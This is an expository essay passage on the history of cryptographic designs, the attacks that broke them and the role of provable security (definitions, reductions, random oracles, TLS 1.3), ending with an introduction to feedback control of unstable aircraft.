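In much of cryptography, someone published a design, someone else broke it, and the designer patched the hole. Stern (2003) writes in *Why Provable Security Matters?* that the people who wrote public-key encryption standards worked by trial and error for several years, until attacks in the late 1990s convinced them that this was not good enough.

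Ordinary testing is weak evidence that a cipher is secure because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. If a thousand randomly chosen bolts hold, few of the others are likely to fail. But if a cipher reveals its key when it encrypts one particular message out of 2⁶⁴, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of including that message, while an attacker who works out which message it is needs only one try. Attacks by experts are a better test, but they cover only the methods the experts thought of.

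A recent case is HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard when the AI company Anthropic set its model Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found a much better attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the number of steps needed to recover the key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. HAWK was based on a stated hard problem rather than designed ad hoc, but the reviewers had missed a symmetry that made the problem easier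 in HAWK's case.

### Guessing messages encrypted with plain RSA

RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1978, is a *public-key* cipher. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a separate private key can decrypt it. The public key consists of an exponent e and a number n, which is the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a number m, the sender computes

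c = mᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who can factor n can work out the private key, but no fast way of factoring large numbers on ordinary computers is publicly known.

Suppose n is 55 and e is 3, and a general sends 2 for hold, 3 for retreat or 4 for attack. These encrypt to 8, 27 and 9. Someone who intercepts a 9 can encrypt all three orders with the public key and see that only "attack" gives 9. Real values of n have hundreds of digits, but the attacker still needs only three encryptions. Recovering a four-digit PIN this way would take at most 10,000 encryptions.

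The attacker has not factored n or found the private key. People assume it is hard to recover a *randomly chosen* m from c, but real messages are often easy to guess.

Plain RSA also lets attackers alter messages they cannot read, because multiplying the encryptions of two numbers gives the encryption of the numbers' product. Suppose a rival intercepts 9, the encryption of a sealed bid of 4. The rival can multiply it by 8, the encryption of 2, to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55. Since 17 is the encryption of 8, the rival has doubled the bid without knowing what it was.

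### The Merkle–Hellman knapsack

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published another early public-key cipher in 1978. They based it on the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a given total (Odlyzko, *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*). To read a message, an attacker has to find which numbers add up to the total.

It is easy to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total if each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, as in 2, 3, 7, 15. To make 24, you must use the 15, because the others add up to only 12. That leaves 9, so you need the 7, and then the 2.

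The recipient keeps such a list secret and publishes a disguised version. Multiplying each number by 17 and taking the remainder after division by 31 gives 3, 20, 26, 7. To send the bits 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth numbers and transmits 36. The recipient multiplies 36 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and again takes the remainder, 24. The recipient then uses the easy list to recover 1011. An outsider has only the total and the disguised list, which in practice would be far longer.

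Computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every knapsack problem. But the cipher's security also depended on disguised easy lists being as hard to solve as any others, which nobody had justified. In December 1978, Shamir and Zippel broke a simplified version of the cipher in *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme*. The full version seemed to them to resist their attack, and they suggested ways to strengthen it. Shamir also argued in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks* that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden easy list was as hard as solving general knapsack problems.

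On 20 April 1982, after years of trying, Shamir found a way to break the basic cipher, according to a news report that a user copied to the online forum Usenet as *Knapsack Code Broken* (dhp, 1982). The attack in Shamir's *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* (1983) relies on the public numbers being multiples of a fast-growing list. Some newspapers and magazines misreported the result, and Lenstra, in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*, corrects a report in *Scientific American* that Shamir had found a fast solution to the knapsack problem itself. The general problem remained as hard as before, but the cipher was broken about four years after publication. In 1984, Ernest Brickell broke a strengthened version that disguised the list several times.

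### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

Also in 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted with Bob's public key. Bob sends back her number and a random number of his own, encrypted with Alice's public key. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted with his public key. Only Alice could have decrypted Bob's message to read that number, so Bob concludes he is talking to her.

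In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest user, Mallory, could impersonate Alice to Bob if she contacted Mallory. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob. Only Alice can decrypt Bob's reply, so Mallory forwards it to her. Alice thinks the new number in it is Mallory's and returns it to him, encrypted with his key. Mallory now knows Bob's number and sends it to Bob, who believes he is talking to Alice.

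This attack works even if nobody can break the encryption. Needham and Schroeder had considered an intruder who could read, copy and replace messages on the network, but had in effect assumed that legitimate users would be honest. They also did not define precisely what Bob was entitled to conclude at the end of the protocol.

The flaw went unnoticed for 17 years, even though the protocol has only three short messages. Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham missed it when they analysed the protocol with a formal logic in 1989. A simple repair is for Bob to put his name in his reply, so Alice can see that it did not come from Mallory. In 1996 Lowe used a program to search every possible exchange in a small network and found no attack on the repaired version. He also proved that, within the model, this result extended to networks of any size.

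### RSA padding and error messages

RSA's designers and users dealt with guessable messages by adding random *padding* before encryption. Version 1.5 of the PKCS #1 standard, which RSA Laboratories published in 1993, requires the padded message to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random bytes and another 0. Web browsers used this format to send servers the secret from which both derived the session keys. Many servers returned an error message if the format was wrong.

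In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could use these errors to decrypt a recorded message. The attacker chooses a number s, multiplies the encrypted message c by sᵉ, and sends the result to the server. The server decrypts it to m × s mod n, for the same reason that the rival could double the bid. If the server returns no error, the decrypted number must begin with 0 and 2, which limits the possible values of m. Repeating this with other values of s, typically about a million times for the key sizes of the day, leaves only one possible value, so the attacker learns the message but not the server's private key.

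The standard did not specify whether the padding had to protect against someone who could submit altered messages and watch the response, a method Stern calls a reaction attack. Theorists had defined security against even stronger attackers by 1991, so the omission was avoidable. The weakness went unnoticed for about five years and was hard to patch. Servers kept the old format and tried to hide the errors, but in 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that variations of the attack still worked on major websites, including Facebook.

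### WEP

The first Wi-Fi standard, from 1997, included an encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy, or WEP. It used a cipher called RC4 to generate a stream of random-looking bits from the network's key and a 24-bit number that changed from packet to packet. The sender encrypted each packet by flipping its bits wherever the stream had a 1, and sent the 24-bit number unencrypted with the packet.

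If two packets use the same stream, an eavesdropper can combine them so that the stream cancels out:

(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the messages, K is the stream, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Anyone who knows or guesses one message can then read the other. There are only about 16.8 million 24-bit numbers, and a busy network could use them all in about five hours. If devices picked them at random, a repeat was more likely than not after about 4,800 packets.

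Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner described these attacks in 2001. They also showed that an attacker could alter a packet without detection, because WEP relied on a checksum meant for accidental errors, which the attacker could adjust to match the change. The same year, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Shamir found that RC4 leaked information about the key when used the way WEP used it. An eavesdropper who collected enough packets could calculate the key, and a longer key barely helped.

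WEP's designers implicitly assumed that RC4 would stay secure under thousands of closely related keys and that a checksum would stop deliberate changes to messages. They never defined "wired equivalent privacy", the goal in the scheme's name, in a way that anyone could check. The weaknesses became widely known after about four years, by which time people were already using the equipment.

### Ciphers that lasted without a proof

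We can't learn how often unproven ciphers fail from a list of famous breaks, because it contains only failures. The US government adopted DES as a standard in 1977 without a proof that breaking it would require solving a hard problem. IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, and the reasons for some design choices were secret.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Shamir published *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the output that occur more often than they would by chance. These patterns reveal information about the key. The method broke some other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. The best version of the attack on DES needed the encryptions of 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, about 140 trillion.

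Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, explained in 1994 that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and had designed DES to resist it, but had kept the method secret at the NSA's request. DES is therefore good evidence that a cipher can last without a proof, but not that designers can do without theory, since the IBM team had a theory of the attack 16 years before the public did. DES was weaker against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. Its main practical weakness was its 56-bit key, which critics had said in the 1970s was too short. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

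AES, which replaced DES in 2001 after a public competition, also has no reduction to a hard problem. Its designers did prove a narrower result, which applies only to differential cryptanalysis. Any pattern of differences across four rounds of the cipher passes through at least 25 of its scrambling tables, and it survives each with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶. Its total probability is therefore at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which is too low to be useful when there are only 2¹²⁸ possible input blocks.

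AES has withstood every serious attack so far. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had sped up the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 rounds instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than a quadrillion years to collect at a billion a second.

Ciphers like AES, in which both sides share the same key, lack a reduction partly because their designers try to remove the mathematical structure that makes such proofs possible. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, explains that they do this because the structure can also give attackers something to exploit. Aumasson bases confidence in these ciphers on thousands of hours of mostly unsuccessful attacks and on what researchers know about how such attacks work. So a cipher can last without a proof, at least when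 designers understand the main attacks and many experts have had years to look for others.

### The unexplained seeds

People sometimes had to trust a standard with neither a proof nor an explanation. In 2000, the US government's standards agency, NIST, published a set of *elliptic curves* for digital signatures. The most widely used ones have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b

with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Their security depends on a problem that people believe is hard on most such curves, but some values of b make it much easier. As *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* recounts, researchers had discovered new classes of weak curves in the mid-1990s and again a few years later.

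In NIST's curves, b came from a *seed*, an arbitrary-looking number that anyone could put through a scrambling function to check the result. This stopped the designers from choosing b first and working backwards to a seed, but they could still have tried seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness only they knew about. If one curve in a trillion had such a weakness, they would have needed about a trillion tries.

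The NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. When the security engineer Steve Weis asked NIST for its records in 2019, the agency replied that it had none, according to Weis's request, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The best available account was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the sentence.

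The story was wrong. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced on 16 October that the company's AI model Claude had found the source of the seeds, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result. For the popular curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd the generator produced.

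This leaves little room for a hidden choice. Valsorda (2026) estimates in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, it would have had only about 30 bits of freedom, or a billion options. The most detailed proposal for how the agency might have planted a weakness needed 70 bits. Nobody has yet explained why the NSA skipped about half of the seeds that would have worked, but Valsorda's estimate allows for that.

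Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, because researchers had publicly attacked them for years and found nothing wrong. The origin of the seeds makes deliberate sabotage much less plausible, but it does not prove the curves secure. If one curve in a thousand had an undiscovered weakness, someone choosing honestly at random could have picked a weak one.

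## Provable security: definitions, reductions and assumptions

One kind of cipher needs no assumption about hard problems, because even unlimited computing power would not break it. In a 1949 paper, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, defined what such a cipher must achieve, proved that an existing cipher achieved it, and worked out how much secret key any such cipher needs.

### Perfect secrecy

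Shannon called secrecy *perfect* if an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message c learns nothing about the original message m, apart from its length. Each possible message must be exactly as likely after the eavesdropper sees c as it was before:

P(m | c) = P(m) for every m and c

The *one-time pad* meets this definition. The sender and recipient share a key of random bits, k, that is as long as the message and that they use only once. The sender transmits c = m ⊕ k, flipping each bit of the message m where the key has a 1. Suppose a general's order is one of four two-bit messages and an eavesdropper intercepts 01. Each order would encrypt to 01 under exactly one key, and the four keys are equally likely, so intercepting 01 gives the eavesdropper no information about which order was sent.

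Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. If there were fewer keys than possible messages, an eavesdropper with enough time could decrypt the ciphertext c with every key, and at least one message would never appear. The eavesdropper could rule that message out, so secrecy would not be perfect. To send a one-gigabyte film with perfect secrecy, two people must therefore already share a gigabyte of secret random bits.

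Users must also never reuse a one-time pad. During the Second World War, a Soviet printing operation duplicated thousands of pages of one-time pads, and American and British codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages. Shannon's proof was correct, but it applies only to pads used once.

### Defining the goal first

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students, found a way to keep much of Shannon's guarantee with a short key. Their 1982 paper addressed how to play poker over a communication line, since an earlier scheme for doing so had leaked whether a card's number was a square. They first defined what it means for encryption to leak nothing useful. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, credits this step with making cryptography a science as well as an art.

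Their definition weakens Shannon's in two ways. It covers only attackers with a feasible amount of computing time, and it tolerates a tiny chance of success. The usual modern version is a game:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
2. A fair coin decides which one to encrypt, and the attacker receives the result.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Guessing blindly succeeds half the time. If an attacker succeeds with probability ½ + ε, ε measures how much the encryption leaks to that attacker. Cryptographers call ε the attacker's *advantage*, though many use 2ε, which runs from 0 to 1. A scheme is secure if every feasible attacker has a negligible advantage.

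The definition is demanding because the attacker's task looks easy. An attacker who could recover the key, read the message or even learn one bit of it could win the game. Plain RSA fails because the attacker can encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext. A secure public-key scheme must therefore use fresh random bits, so that the same message encrypts differently each time.

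Goldwasser and Micali built a scheme that does this. To encrypt a 0, the sender transmits a random square modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a 1, the sender transmits a random non-square of a kind that outsiders cannot easily distinguish from a square. The recipient can tell them apart because he or she knows the primes. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who wins the game can also tell squares from these non-squares without the primes, which people believe is hard. The scheme is very inefficient because it turns each bit of the message into a number hundreds of digits long.

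Cryptographers also vary what the attacker may do. Stern describes a series of games with increasingly powerful attackers. The most powerful attacker may have any encrypted message decrypted except the target, both before and after seeing the target. This attacker can defeat any scheme that lets people alter messages they cannot read. In the earlier sealed-bid example, the rival could double the encrypted bid, have the result decrypted and halve the answer.

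### One reduction in full

A *pseudorandom generator*, G, is a procedure that stretches a short random seed, s, into a much longer string that looks random. With a good generator, two people who share a 128-bit seed could encrypt a long message as

c = m ⊕ G(s)

This is a one-time pad with G(s) in place of the long random key. It can't be perfectly secret, because there are far fewer seeds than messages, but it may be secure against any feasible attacker.

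Suppose someone has a program that takes a string and outputs 1 if it thinks the string came from the generator, or 0 if it thinks the string is truly random. The program's advantage is

P(output 1 | string from G) − P(output 1 | random string)

Rogaway gives the example of a generator that ignores its seed and always outputs 200 zeros. A program that outputs 1 only when its input is 200 zeros has an advantage of almost exactly 1, so the generator is useless. A program that tries every seed has a large advantage against even a good generator, but for 128-bit seeds this would take about 10²² years at a billion seeds a second. A generator is secure if no feasible program has more than a negligible advantage.

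Now suppose that an attacker wins the message game against this cipher with probability ½ + ε. Anyone can use that attacker, without knowing how it works, to test a string Y of unknown origin:

1. Start the attacker and let it choose m₀ and m₁.
2. Toss a coin to pick one of them, m, and give the attacker m ⊕ Y.
3. If the attacker guesses the coin correctly, output 1. Otherwise output 0.

If Y came from the generator, the attacker is seeing exactly what it would see in a real attack, so it is right with probability ½ + ε. If Y is truly random, the attacker is facing a one-time pad. By Shannon's proof, what it sees does not depend on the coin, so it is right with probability exactly ½. The test therefore outputs 1 more often for the generator than for random strings, and the difference is

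(½ + ε) − ½ = ε

For example, an attacker who is right 51% of the time gives a test with an advantage of 0.01. The test would output 1 for about 51,000 of 100,000 strings from the generator, compared with about 50,000 of 100,000 random strings. Chance would rarely shift either count by more than a few hundred.

This argument is a *reduction*. It turns any successful attack on the cipher into a successful test of the generator that takes hardly longer to run. If no feasible test of the generator works, no feasible attack on the cipher works either, including attacks nobody has thought of.

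The reduction does not prove that the generator is secure. It also covers only this game, in which the attacker sees one encrypted message and cannot alter anything. If the sender uses the same seed twice, the two identical strings cancel out when the ciphertexts are XORed, as happened in the Wi-Fi scheme WEP. If the attacker can get altered ciphertexts decrypted, it can flip one bit of c, ask for the decryption and flip that bit back to recover the message.

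### Why the proofs remain conditional

Nobody has proved that a secure pseudorandom generator exists. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, settling a famous open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, in a technical sense, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check quickly. Whether some seed produces a given string is a problem in NP, because anyone can check a proposed seed by running the generator. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly determine whether such a seed exists, and so distinguish the generator's output from truly random strings.

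Whether P and NP differ was still an open question in December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) said there were no good approaches to it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the chance that they differ at 96%. He wrote this the day after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic version of the conjecture, which researchers had long considered a warm-up for the original.

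A proof that P and NP differ would not show that ciphers are safe. It would show that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, but a cipher needs a problem that is hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. A proof that P equals NP would not necessarily break ciphers either, because any algorithm that solves NP problems in polynomial time might still be too slow to use.

### Proofs with numbers in them

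Early proofs had little influence on the ciphers people used. They showed that an attacker's advantage would become negligible as keys grew longer, but not how long a key had to be. A cipher like DES has only one key length, so such results did not apply to it.

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway encountered this problem when they went from MIT to IBM. In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (2016), Rogaway recalls colleagues asking about Kerberos, a login system from MIT that no cryptographer there had worked on. One paper explained its design as a play in which a developer proposes protocols and a friendly critic breaks them. The design is finished when the critic runs out of objections. Rogaway was dismayed because nobody had defined what Kerberos was supposed to achieve.

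Bellare and Rogaway set out to prove results about ciphers that people already used. They assumed that the output of a cipher such as DES or AES is hard to distinguish from random without the key, then calculated how secure a larger system built from that cipher would be.

One of the systems they studied, with Joe Kilian, was CBC-MAC, which computes a short tag to show that a message is genuine. The sender encrypts the first block of the message, combines the result with the next block using ⊕, encrypts again, and so on. The final result is the tag. If an attacker sees the tags of q messages, each m blocks long, and the cipher has n-bit blocks, then the chance of forging a tag for a new message is at most

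(advantage in telling the cipher from random) + 2m²q²/2ⁿ

For AES, where n is 128, the second term is 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 million billion, after a billion messages of one kilobyte each. For DES, which has 64-bit blocks, the same formula gives a number far greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. A known attack can in fact forge tags with blocks of that size after about four billion messages.

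The proof requires all messages to be the same length. Without this condition, an attacker who sees that a one-block message M has the tag T also knows the tag of the two-block message made up of M followed by M ⊕ T. Encrypting the first block gives T, XORing T with M ⊕ T gives M, and encrypting M gives T again.

A concrete proof also shows how much security the reduction loses. Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* describes a reduction that turns an attack taking T steps into a solution of the hard problem taking f(T) steps. Suppose the best solution takes 2⁸⁰ steps. If f(T) is about T, the reduction is *tight*, and an attack must also take about 2⁸⁰ steps. If f(T) is T², the proof rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps. A computer running a billion steps a second could complete 2⁴⁰ steps in about 18 minutes. The cipher may be much safer than that, but its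 users need longer keys for the proof to guarantee that an attack takes about 2⁸⁰ steps.

### Random oracles

Bellare and Rogaway often could not find a security proof for any public-key encryption or signature scheme fast enough to use. Many schemes use a *hash function*, which scrambles an input of any length into a short output. As a compromise, they proposed in 1993 to prove such schemes secure as if the hash function were a *random oracle*, a public black box that returns a random string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated.

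A proof in the random oracle model treats a hash function as random, but no real hash function is, since anyone can read its code. In *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (1999), Bellare claims only that such a proof rules out attacks that also treat the hash function as random, as many attacks do in practice. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi had already shown in 1998 that some schemes are secure in this model but insecure with every real hash function. They had designed these schemes to fail, and many cryptographers thought that sensibly designed schemes were safe.

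### Mistakes in proofs

In 1994, Bellare and Rogaway used random oracles to design OAEP, a way of padding a message before encrypting it with RSA. RSA Laboratories adopted it in 1998, after Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the padding in its earlier standard. Bellare wrote that RSA Laboratories chose OAEP because it "had been proven to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks".

Victor Shoup then noticed that the proof covered only attackers who ask for decryptions before they see the target message, whereas Bleichenbacher's attacker asks afterwards. Shoup also showed that a proof against this stronger attack was unlikely to work for every function of RSA's type. Stern writes that Bellare and Rogaway had never claimed to cover the stronger attack, but Bellare's sentence shows how easily people could think they had. Other cryptographers soon found a new proof that relies on special properties of RSA, and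 OAEP did not have to change.

The security proof for OCB2 was wrong, and the scheme itself turned out to be insecure. Rogaway published OCB2, which encrypts and authenticates messages, in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. In work presented in 2019, Akiko Inoue, Tetsu Iwata, Kazuhiko Minematsu and Bertram Poettering showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitable two-block message can combine its parts into a forgery that the recipient will accept as genuine. The proof relied on two components that are secure together only if OCB2 never applies both to the same secret mask, but an attacker could make it do so. The mistake went unnoticed for 14 years. It didn't affect the versions before and after OCB2.

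### Attacks outside the definition

SSH is a protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers. In 2002, Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre proved that slightly modified versions of its encryption were secure. Their definition assumed that each encrypted packet arrives whole, but packets arrive in pieces, and the recipient decrypts the first block to learn the packet's length.

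Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson exploited this in 2009. Their attacker copies a block from an earlier packet, sends it as the start of a new one, and adds data a little at a time until the recipient reports an error. The amount of data sent reveals the length the recipient read, and so 32 bits of the secret text in the copied block. Against the widely used OpenSSH, only about one attempt in 262,000 succeeded, and each failure broke the connection. The following year, Paterson and Watson defined security for packets that arrive in pieces and proved another mode of SSH secure under that definition.

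A definition can also omit something that users take for granted. In 1997, Rogaway and three colleagues defined security for shared-key encryption only in terms of privacy. He later realised that users also expect encryption to reject altered messages, and that they often fail to supply good random bits. Between 2000 and 2006, he and others developed a definition of *authenticated encryption*, which covers both privacy and the rejection of altered messages, and requires only a number that never repeats, such as a counter, rather than random bits.

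### Hard problems that turned out to be easy

SIKE was a public-key scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if they were large enough. It was secure only if finding a secret map between two elliptic curves was hard. In July 2022, NIST chose it as one of four schemes for further study. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had found a way to recover its keys. Their attack broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer.

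The reduction was still correct, but the problem it relied on was easy. SIKE's public key revealed where the secret map sent certain points, and Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to work out the map from this information. Nobody knows a fast way to find the map without this information. The Merkle–Hellman knapsack cipher had failed similarly, because its designers used an easy special case of a hard problem.

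Researchers have also been wrong about a much more general assumption, the *exponential time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Many other results about hard problems had depended on it.

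The new algorithm does not threaten ciphers in practice. The exponent in its running time is proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which is only slightly smaller than n. Even if the unknown constant were 1, the formula would need 2⁶⁴ variables before the exponent fell to three-quarters of n. But the hypothesis had lasted 27 years, far longer than SIKE.

### Fiat–Shamir proofs of false statements

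A customer who pays another company to run a large computation may want proof that the answer is right. In some protocols, the company commits to its answer and the customer replies with random questions that a cheating company would almost certainly fail. The *Fiat–Shamir* method, from 1986, removes the need for this exchange by having the company compute each question itself, by hashing everything it has sent so far. If the hash function were a random oracle, a cheating company could not arrange to get easy questions.

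In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to cheat against a standard protocol of this kind that people had used in practice. They put the hash function inside the computation that the company is meant to prove things about. The computation can then calculate in advance the questions that will be asked about it and adjust for them. For any program and any false answer, they could write another program that does the same job but comes with a proof of the false answer that passes the check.

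The attack works whichever hash function the protocol uses. The attacker must be able to influence how someone writes the program, so the attack does not break every use of Fiat–Shamir, and it does not apply to ordinary Fiat–Shamir signatures. But it showed that the gap between random oracles and real hash functions can matter even in a protocol that nobody designed to fail.

### The dispute over what proofs are worth

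The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began criticising provable security in 2004, before several of these failures. On their website, *Another Look at Provable Security*, they call for a "more skeptical and less credulous attitude". They argue that the best cryptographers have always questioned assumptions and exaggerated claims, and that confidence in proofs can discourage such questioning.

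In 2005, Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a protocol for agreeing on a shared key, as a provably secure improvement on an older protocol called MQV. He removed a check on incoming keys because the proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes then found a mistake in the proof and showed that some versions of HMQV were open to attack without the check.

Theorists responded sharply. Goldreich wrote in 2006 that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim. Damgård replied in more detail and agreed that a proof never establishes security outright, that loose reductions are worth less than tight ones, and that every proof applies only within some model of the attacker. Bellare had conceded similar points in 1999 and thought "reductionist security" a more accurate name than "provable security".

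Damgård draws a different conclusion. Designs usually fail because an attacker finds a way around the hard problem. Bleichenbacher's attack, for instance, decrypted RSA messages without solving the RSA problem. If the designers had attempted even a loose reduction covering that kind of attacker, they would either have proved that no such shortcut existed or found that they could not prove it and looked for the reason.

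Critics also complained that designers add complications just to make a proof work. Damgård replies that such a complication may be what stops an attack nobody has discovered. He gives the example of an attacker who records all the encrypted traffic on a network and then breaks into some of the computers, using what each one reveals to choose the next. At the time, nobody could prove that ordinary encryption limits this attacker to the messages sent to those computers, though it seems obvious. The schemes with a proof were much slower. Damgård sees nothing wrong with using ordinary encryption anyway, as long as people know they are taking a risk.

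Damgård's argument about shortcuts is convincing for reductions with a moderate loss. For a real key of fixed length, though, a reduction can be so loose that it rules out no feasible attack, and Koblitz and Menezes are right that such a reduction offers little practical assurance. The HMQV and OCB2 cases also support their warning that experts can overlook mistakes in long proofs. But neither case shows that designers do better without proofs. Menezes and the team that broke OCB2 could find precise errors partly because the designers had stated their claims exactly.

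### TLS before and after 2018

The history of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, offers a rough comparison. Engineers designed its 1990s predecessor, SSL, and the early versions of TLS largely without proofs. Researchers then found attacks, and engineers patched the flaws. BEAST in 2011, Lucky Thirteen in 2013 and POODLE in 2014 all exploited the way these protocols used block ciphers. Lucky Thirteen measured tiny differences in how long a server took to reject a bad message.

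The engineers designing TLS 1.3 invited researchers to analyse it before release, and the design went through 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018. Several teams proved that the main key exchange was secure under stated assumptions, and others used software to search for attacks. In 2016 Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe found that adding a planned login feature to the tenth draft would let an attacker impersonate a user. The engineers changed the design before release, so nobody had to replace equipment already in use. TLS 1.3 also allows only authenticated encryption, which Rogaway expected to end the long series of attacks on how TLS encrypts data.

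The proofs still did not cover an attack that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019. It works against two computers that share a key in advance, when either may start a connection. An attacker sends one computer's messages back to it, and it accepts them as coming from the other. The proofs had in effect assumed that a computer would not use the same key both to start and to answer connections. The attack does not affect ordinary web browsing, where servers identify themselves with certificates.

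TLS 1.3 had fewer serious design flaws after its release than its predecessors, but proofs were not the only reason. Its engineers had learned from two decades of attacks, removed many old features that had caused trouble, and had far more help from experts. A team with the same experience and reviewers but no proofs might have done nearly as well, although it would have had no systematic way to tell which attackers its design could withstand.

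## Control theory and aircraft that are unstable by design

The engineers who designed TLS 1.3 could correct their mistakes in draft, but a mistake in the control system of an unstable aircraft can destroy the aircraft within seconds. Engineers still build such aircraft on purpose, and they use control theory, the mathematics of feedback, to work out before takeoff whether a computer can hold one steady.

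### A ball in a bowl and a ball on a hill

A ball at the bottom of a bowl is stable because it rolls back if you nudge it. A ball balanced on top of a hill rolls away, and it speeds up as the slope gets steeper. Near the top, its distance from the balance point soon grows as

x(t) = x₀e^(pt)

Here x₀ is the starting deviation, t is the time in seconds and p is the growth rate. The deviation doubles every 0.69/p seconds. If p is 6 per second, it doubles about every 0.12 seconds, and a tilt of a tenth of a degree would grow to 40 degrees in one second.

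Suppose a gust tips an aircraft's nose up. The wings then meet the air at a steeper angle and produce more lift. If the extra lift acts behind the centre of gravity, it pushes the tail up and the nose back down, much as the feathers on an arrow keep it pointing forwards. If the extra lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, it pushes the nose up further, which adds still more lift.

Making an aircraft stable increases its drag. In *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) explains that a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the lift from the wings. The wings must produce extra lift to compensate, and the aircraft must carry the weight of the tail. A less stable aircraft needs less of this downward force. It can also turn faster, because a stable aircraft resists changes in direction from its pilot as well as from gusts.

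### Feedback and delay

If a feedback controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with strength k, then

dx/dt = px − kx

and the growth rate becomes p − k. With p at 6 and k at 10, the deviation halves every 0.17 seconds instead of doubling every 0.12.

The controller takes time to measure the deviation, calculate a response and move the control surfaces, the hinged parts that steer the aircraft. If the nose is swinging up and down twice a second and each correction arrives a quarter of a second late, a push meant to lower the nose arrives when the nose is already too low. Pushing harder makes the swings grow faster. The lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) list flight control among the benefits of feedback and instability among its dangers.

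In this simple model, no choice of k works unless the delay is shorter than 1/p seconds. For a growth rate of 6, the limit is 0.17 seconds, and people usually take at least 0.2 seconds to react to something they see. A skilled pilot can gain a little time by watching how fast the nose is moving as well as where it is, but Stein would not expect anyone to keep this up for long.

### Governors and the Wright Flyer

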